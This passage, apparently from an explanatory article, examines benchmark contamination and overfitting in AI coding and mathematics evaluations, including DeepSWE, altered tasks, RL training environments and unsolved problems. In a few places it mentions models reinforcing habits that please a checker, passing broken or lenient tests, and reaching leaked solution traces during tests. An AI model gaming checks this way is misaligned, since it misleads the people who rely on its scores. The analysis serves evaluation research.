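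The rate could also be too low for some commercial models. Developers now generate large numbers of reworded problems, and Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training data to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

Researchers who can't see the training data can change a benchmark's tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. DeepSWE's designers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so a model could not have learned the solutions from the projects' public code.

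MaxxBench changes a task's requirements or its starting code, for example by requiring lowercase file names, and adjusts the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that such changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. The paper repeats the comparison with two models, using the same harness for the original and changed tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

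The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. A programmer who can build a feature can usually also give its files lower-case names, so a large drop is surprising. But the altered tasks may also be harder. An extra requirement is one more thing to overlook, and a change in the starting code can make a straightforward solution awkward. Each model also had four attempts at every original task but only two at every altered one, which makes the score on the altered tasks noisier but does not bias it.

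If the two sets of tasks differed only in difficulty, equally able models' scores should fall by about the same amount whether or not the models had been trained on the originals. The two models in the replication show little sign of a difference. On the Rasch scale, an increase in difficulty that lowered DeepSeek's score from 75.8% to 62.5% would lower Kimi's from 83.8% to about 73%. Kimi scored 68%, but with so few tasks the 5-point gap could easily be chance.

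A model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out would make a better comparison, because it could not have trained on the original tasks. Its drop in score on the altered tasks would show how much harder the alterations made them. If newer models with similar original scores dropped further, the extra drop would be good evidence of preparation for the original tasks. Experienced programmers could also try both versions, which would measure the difference in difficulty without using a model.

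### Models that fall by different amounts

Some models' scores fall much further than others' when a benchmark changes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaces an earlier test of whether a model's code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested the same models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
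|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

SWE-2 was 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and 19 behind on the new one. A uniform increase in difficulty would not separate two models with nearly equal scores this much. Some developers may have prepared their models more closely for tasks like those in version 1.1. Or the new version may test something that the old one hardly did. Models that are equally good at small changes may differ greatly at large ones, and the new version's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. Its grading criteria also put more weight on thoroughness.

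In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that leading models' scores fell within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated the scores of some mid-tier models.

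Longer tasks could produce much the same result without any contamination. Suppose a DeepSWE task were like five ordinary tasks in a row, all of which must succeed. A model that completes 39% of ordinary tasks would then complete 0.39⁵, or less than 1%, of DeepSWE tasks, while one that completes 90% would complete 59%. The weaker model's 39% would still be an accurate score for short tasks.

Testing agents in unfamiliar programming languages changes the material without making the programs longer. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares six agents on mainstream benchmarks and on EsoLang-Bench, which uses four unfamiliar languages. The agents' scores were much further apart on EsoLang-Bench, partly because the agents were near the maximum on some of the mainstream tests, which hides differences between them. But the paper also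 describes agents adapting by metaprogramming (writing programs that write programs). An agent that adapts this way has applied some of its programming skill well beyond the languages it practised most.

### How a benchmark becomes a training environment

Reinforcement learning makes it easy to turn a type of test into training material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a command-line task as a package with five parts: a public instruction, a working computer environment, a reference solution, a private program that checks the result, and settings for running it. The checking program's output can serve as a test score or a training reward without any change to the package.

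In a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness in its choices, and the checker grades each attempt. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts earn 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely, without needing to show the model a correct solution. Over thousands of tasks, this reinforces whatever raises the checker's grade, which may be better programming or just a habit that earns higher grades from this checker.

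An all-or-nothing grade wastes many attempts, because the model learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails or every attempt passes. If a model has a chance q of solving a task, eight attempts all get the same grade with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% for q = 0.1 and 66% for q = 0.05. Developers sometimes give partial credit so that a model can learn from tasks it can't yet finish.

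Developers also need a large supply of tasks, which software can now make from existing benchmarks. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses language models to rewrite programming tasks into harder ones. When GPT-5.4-mini did the rewriting, 97.7% of the new tasks were valid, compared with 79.3% for a method that started from the problem rather than the solution. The new tasks lowered the pass rates of both small and leading models. *BenchEvolver* introduces a harder benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, and also tests the rewritten tasks as reinforcement-learning material for the family of models that produced them, so the same method could supply both a new test and practice for it.

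### Experiments that favour broad transfer

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, found that practice in such environments also improved results on other benchmarks. Practice that taught only the habits of one benchmark should help little on others. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change an existing software project, as in SWE-bench, and in the other 700 it worked in a command line, as in Terminal-Bench.

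The reward was the share of checks on the requested work that the model passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. But if a change to a project broke any existing feature that the tests covered, the reward was zero, even if the change passed all 12 new checks.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six benchmarks. None of the training tasks overlapped with them, and four of the benchmarks came out after the training tasks were collected.

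| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | How it differs from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Same format, different harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder and longer tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 |
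| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Builds lasting hours, different harness |

The combined improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, even on the newer benchmarks alone. The model also improved in harnesses it had not used in training, and on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks were far longer than any in its training. This is good evidence of transfer to the third level, at least within programming.

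Before training, the model's median failed attempt at a DeepSWE task still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It often built most of a feature but missed a requirement, or tested only the cases its code already handled. On the tasks it newly solved after training, it implemented the whole specification and checked its work against the requirements. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training taught the model how to finish its work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

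A small gain in thoroughness can produce a large gain in score. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it will meet all ten about 35% of the time. At 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Someone who wants a finished feature would value this improvement, even though the model may not understand programming any better.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and benefits if they prove effective. They ran each benchmark only once after training, and on SWE-Marathon the number of solved tasks rose only from one to five. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, they compared their own result with a published score instead of running the original model. Such comparisons can be unreliable because different sources can report different scores for the same model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*,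 notes that Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3%. On DeepSWE, however, the table may understate the gain, because it uses the published score of 31.0% for the original model, which scored 26.5% in Surge's own run.

All six benchmarks also resemble the training tasks in that hidden automatic checks decide the result. A model could learn to satisfy such checks in general. An earlier experiment by the same group makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The group trained a model on long office tasks with no software engineering, and the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

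*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* found broad gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given solutions. After training on 2,852 records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solving command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-27B improved on all 12 benchmarks in the study, including tests of office automation and general reasoning. Part of the gain may come from the stronger model rather than from practice on similar tasks, because the records also pass on that model's methods for planning and checking its work.

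Some training methods may transfer better than others. Mehta and colleagues cite two examples. In a 2025 study by Chu and others, reinforcement learning carried over to changed rules and images, while supervised fine-tuning led to memorisation. In work by Huan and others, reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred better to other subjects than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. This could partly explain why Olmo 3, which Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked answers, gained so little outside MuSR. But the experiments also differ in model size and task variety, and variety may matter as much as the method. Olmo 3 was trained on variations of 125 puzzles, and the Surge model on 1,700 different projects and problems.

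Yue and others (2025), also cited by Mehta and colleagues, are more sceptical. They argue that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks comes from making a model more likely to give solutions it could already find occasionally. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Training might raise its chance on the first attempt to 70%. On this view, the training has made an existing capability more reliable. That still helps someone who can't tell which of ten answers is right, but it gives less reason to expect the model to solve problems it previously couldn't.

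### From other benchmarks to real work

There is much less evidence about the fourth level. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the automatic grading of SWE-bench Verified with review by software maintainers, and found that maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the tests. METR warns that a simple reading of benchmark scores can overestimate how useful agents are, but it does not say the result proves a fundamental limit, since agents might do better with human feedback or a better set-up.

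This gap can exist even in a model that was never trained for SWE-bench, because tests check only some of what maintainers want. To find out whether training for benchmarks improves real work, researchers could show maintainers changes written by a model before and after such training, without saying which were which. If the share they accepted rose along with the benchmark score, the gain would have reached the fourth level.

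Another check is to test models on companies' private code, because its solutions are not on the public web. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, taken from software that companies had licensed to the lab. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 38.8%, compared with 67.4% on DeepSWE in the figures Marie collected. The difference could come from less familiar code, harder tasks or company rules that are difficult to infer. Because there were only ten tasks, the 38.8% is also a very rough estimate of how well the model would do at other companies.

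## Whether secret, new or unsolved problems restore the inference

Specific Labs tested models on private code because the solutions were not on the public web. Other benchmark designers keep their test items secret, write new ones or use problems that nobody has solved. If one of these methods kept a test from becoming training material, a good score would again support the kind of inference psychologists draw from an intelligence test. But secrecy protects only the items themselves, and a model can benefit from training on much other material.

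### Five routes to an answer

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which information about an answer can reach a model. The first four occur through training and the fifth occurs during the test. Two examples in the table come from medical genetics, where test-writers often base questions on published reports of patients with rare diseases.

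| What reaches the model | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | The training data include a web page with an exam question and its answer | Keeping the items secret |
| The source document | A question asks which gene caused a patient's disease, and the training data include the case report behind it | Checking where items come from, or writing items that combine several sources |
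| The later outcome | A question asks for a prediction of which gene causes a disease, but scientists identified the gene before the model's training ended | Asking about things that were still unknown when training ended |
| The pattern | The test has new word problems built like thousands in the training data | Changing details that should not matter, such as names and numbers, or generating fresh items |
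| An answer found during the test | A model with access to the web comes across the answer while it works | Cutting off outside access and reviewing the record of each run |

Keeping a test set secret only prevents models from training on the test items themselves. A model may still have learned from a case report published years before anyone wrote the question, or already know about a relevant discovery. A developer who knows that a test consists of word problems can also generate a million similar ones for training without seeing the test. Whether a model can look up answers during the test depends on the conditions of each run, so the benchmark's designers cannot guarantee that this won't happen when others use the test later.

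Test questions can be hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending them to the company's computers. Secrecy also does not stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the capability the test is meant to measure. Whether a case report contaminates a test therefore depends on what the test is for. Learning from the report isn't contamination if the test is meant to measure knowledge of genetics, since medical students learn the same way. But if the test is meant to measure reasoning from symptoms to a gene, the model may have recalled the answer without reasoning.

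The pattern is the hardest route to judge because most learning consists of picking up patterns. Angulo and colleagues propose that testers decide before the test which changes to an item should make no difference, and publish the scores on the original and changed items. They treat a gap larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the scores depend on the pattern.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the public test environments of SWE-Bench Pro contained traces of later solutions. Models could reach these traces during the test, which raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. Checking the training data would not have found this problem, because the traces were in the test environments.

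Readers of a score can seldom tell which of the five routes to the answers were open to the model. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders examine 38 documents, including benchmark papers and developers' reports on their own models. Only 5% of the documents fully described a safeguard against leaked test items, 8% against later outcomes, 8% against patterns, and none against source documents. In 21 of the documents, the model could have found answers during the test, and only one of these fully described the precautions. The two outsiders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough, but no document covered all five routes.

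### Private benchmarks and saturation

If leaked test items were the main reason that scores rise, benchmarks with secret items should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, checked this with 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that appeared repeatedly in developers' reports or in much-cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when testers can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and those models are close to the highest level anyone has observed. They measured this with the index

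S = exp(−(gap / error)²)

where the gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth best, and the error is the standard error of that difference. If the top five models have equal scores, S is 1. If the gap is several times the error, S is close to 0.

On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

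The total of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. If a test has 10,000 items, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%, the usual standard error of the difference is about 0.44 points. The gap is more than four times the error, so S is practically 0. But they replaced the number of items with its square root, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. The test then counts as having 100 items, the error grows to 4.4 points and S becomes 0.82. When they used the true number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the choice of error affects the claim that nearly half are saturated more than it affects the comparison of public and private benchmarks.

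A more serious weakness of that comparison is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose private benchmarks became saturated half as often as public ones, say 25% of the time instead of 50%. There would still be a 26% chance that at least two of the four were saturated, giving a rate at least as high as the public 50%. The study therefore gives little reason to believe that secrecy makes no difference. It is better evidence against the belief that a private benchmark is safe from saturation.

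If the finding holds up, it could mean that leaks are not what drives scores up, which would fit the small effect of the detected leaks on DeepSeek's and Hy3's average scores. It could also mean that secrecy fails because developers can still practise on the same kind of question. Akhtar and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, suggesting that repeated exposure to a fixed format encourages developers to optimise for it even when no items have leaked, but they say their analysis cannot identify the cause.

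Both explanations could be true. Leaks could add little to most scores while practice on the pattern adds a lot. Real improvement would produce the same result, because a model that got better at mathematics would do better on both public and private tests. The index measures only how close the top models' scores are. Five models can score close together at 30% or at 95%, so the index does not show how far scores have risen or why.

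Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as one that remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. Scores on its first two versions have since passed 95%, so careful design seems to have delayed the rise in scores but not prevented it.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but did not disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 4.6-point difference reflects better programming, practice on that kind of task or faulty tests.

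Leading scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the tasks, with five engineers reviewing each flagged task, and concluded that about 30% were broken. It then withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been about 70%. Some of the passes behind the 80.3% must therefore have come from tasks that OpenAI considered broken, either because the tests were too lenient or because the model met requirements that the task did not state.

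Ganhotra wants every leaderboard and every company's internal benchmarks to come with an audit trail that covers manual checks, hidden requirements and precautions against leaks. An independent organisation could keep the items secret and still publish this information. Readers would then have to trust the organisation's auditors instead of the company whose model is being tested.

### A benchmark written from scratch

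Another approach is to write new tasks, so that at first no model can have trained on them. SWE-bench's problems came from changes programmers had already made to public projects, but the company Datacurve commissioned new problems for DeepSWE, which it released in May 2026.

According to *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), programmers compete to write tasks on a platform that Datacurve runs, and many of them maintain the projects their tasks come from. They know which changes would be useful and what a project's maintainers would accept. Most projects supply only one task, which limits how much especially strong performance on a few projects can raise a model's score.

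The instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, about five times as long. The agent has to work out which parts of the project to change. The tests check what the software does, not how its code is organised. If a task asks for a function that handles both immediate and delayed operations, the tests try both and ignore the names of internal parts. This avoids a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests required names that were not in the task description.

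Datacurve published the reference solutions along with the tasks, so anyone could check them. *Auditing DeepSWE* (kimjune011, 2026) describes an outside programmer's attempt to do so in the week of the release. All 113 solutions failed at first because of a mistake in his set-up. After he corrected it, four still failed their own tests, and he could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software since Datacurve built the task. The check cost less than a dollar. He also looked for one task's solution in the public project and did not find it. This is consistent with Datacurve's claim of originality, but he checked only one of the 113 tasks this way.

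At the release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of any other company's model, according to VentureBeat. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists later scores. The table compares three companies' first results with the results Datacurve had published for newer models by September 22.

| Company | May 2026 | September 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 70% | GPT-6 Astra: 74.1% | 4.1 |
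| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 28% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 73.8% | 45.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 24% | Kimi K3: 68.5% | 44.5 |

Developers have since reported higher scores from their own tests, including 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full and 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The top score therefore rose by about nine points in five months, while some models that had been far behind nearly caught up.

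DeepSWE may already be saturated by one definition, because the top models' scores are so close together. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues comes to about 0.96 for the five highest scores that LLM Reference lists, partly because their formula counts the benchmark's 113 tasks as fewer than 11. But Stanford AIMS Lab rates the benchmark as not saturated on its *DeepSWE* page, and even the best models still fail about a fifth of the tasks.

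### What the rise on DeepSWE can mean

The first scores are the easiest to interpret. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before Datacurve published the tasks, so the model's 70% score is unlikely to depend on its having seen them. According to Epoch AI, agents also work without internet access, so they cannot look up the published solutions during the test. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could complete many substantial programming tasks that were new to it. It does not show how much the score depended on training on similar tasks.

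Models released after May could have trained on the tasks and their solutions. This could explain why two newer models scored much lower on altered DeepSWE tasks, but the alterations may simply have made the tasks harder.

Practice on similar tasks can also raise the score considerably, as it did for Kimi K2.7 Code. Mehta and colleagues also found that as this model solved more tasks, the median number of steps it took per task fell from 150 to 98. Developers have good reason to buy such practice material, and Datacurve's main business is producing training data for programming. Shi says the company uses DeepSWE to test whether such data improve models. That is a sensible use for a benchmark, but it means one company both defines the test and sells material that could help models pass it.

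A model can improve on one programming benchmark without getting better at other programming tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven models with versions that developers had fine-tuned for SWE-bench. On three other programming benchmarks, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% for the original models to 43.1% for the fine-tuned versions. Nearly half of the new failures were format errors, such as answers written as if for a different kind of test, and the rest were programming errors.

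Part of the rise may come from the conditions of the test. In June, Datacurve released version 1.1, which grades the work in a separate environment and removes leftover material that could reveal a solution, so the May and September scores do not come from exactly the same test. Scores also depend on the amount of computing used. Anthropic reported that one of its models scored 57.7% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting and 68.8% at the highest.

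Some high scores also come from versions that customers cannot use. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE in a setting that Meta was still holding back for safety tests.

The scores seem to be reproducible. Gupta and colleagues ran 17 models on DeepSWE five times each, using their own harness. Across DeepSWE and three similar benchmarks, they matched or exceeded the published figure in 61 of 66 cases. Four of the other five were on SWE-Bench Pro, where traces of solutions in the public version could have raised the published scores. Companies are therefore unlikely to have exaggerated their results or relied on a special harness to get them. But these reruns can't rule out that the models were trained for the test, since that would raise their scores in any harness.

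The best explanation is probably a mixture of better models and more practice, but the scores can't show how much each contributed. Datacurve could measure the effect of learning from the published material by asking the same programmers for tasks that it never publishes. If a newer model did much better on the 113 public tasks than on the unpublished ones, and GPT-5.5 did not, the newer model had probably learned from the published material. With 50 unpublished tasks, the margin of error for a model scoring about 75% would be around 14 points, so only a large effect would be detectable. Practice on the general pattern would raise both scores, so this comparison would not detect it.

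### Problems that nobody has solved

The solution to an unsolved problem cannot be in a model's training data or be looked up during the test, unless someone has already solved the problem in a paper that specialists overlooked. A model that solves a truly open problem may still rely heavily on the mathematics it has read and the proofs it has practised, as any mathematician does.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore made at least some progress on roughly 9% of the problems.

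Because an unsolved problem has no answer key, somebody has to check the solution itself. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Proof-checking software such as Lean can catch such mistakes. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if a step is missing. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the problem mathematicians meant. About 45% of the papers came with code for a software check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

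Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published an ordinary proof and a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case the year before.

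If a model proves a conjecture that experts had tried and failed to prove for decades, the usual doubts about benchmark scores do not undermine that achievement. Training the model on similar proofs does not inflate the result, because the proof, unlike an answer to an MMLU question, is valuable in itself. But people who infer from the proof that the model is good at mathematics in general, or at reasoning, are treating the conjecture as a sample of a wider range of problems, and that inference needs more evidence.

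### How reliably, where and in which model

One success shows that a system can do something, but not how often it will. A model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Anyone who sees only the solution cannot tell this model from one that succeeds every time.

The manuscripts are more informative because the number of problems attempted is known. But the 9% figure does not measure reliability in the way a benchmark score is meant to. It includes partial progress, so the share of complete solutions is lower. Some of the 4,000 problems may also be far beyond any present method, and nobody knows how many. The low percentage does not show that the model is weak, since a specialist would be proud to solve a handful of these problems in a career. But a mathematician with one particular open problem could not count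 on the model to solve it.

The results also don't show what the system can do in other fields. In mathematics, a model can try many approaches, and a program can check whether a proof is valid. No such program exists for checking a doctor's diagnosis or a lawyer's advice to a client. The habits that make a model good at proofs may also help in medicine and law, but the evidence has to come from tests in those fields, where all five routes can be open again.

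The model in question may also differ from the one that people can use. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when it posted the manuscripts. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that this model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. According to the software company MindStudio, the model solved two problems in its official run on a separate benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Repeated attempts, costing more than $220,000 in computing, raised the total to five.

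The contrast between 98% and two out of 68 means that even a nearly perfect score on very hard solved problems was a poor guide to how often the model would solve open ones. It does not mean that the FrontierMath score was inflated. Unsolved problems are what remains after mathematicians have solved what they could, so they should be much harder than problems with known answers.

It is also hard to say how far the released model is behind the unreleased one. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%, and the two models worked on different problems. OpenAI could give GPT-6 Astra the same 4,000 problems with the same prompts and count the proofs that pass a checker. The comparison would be fair only for a model that finished training before October and had no web access, because the manuscripts are now public and the solved problems can become training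 material.
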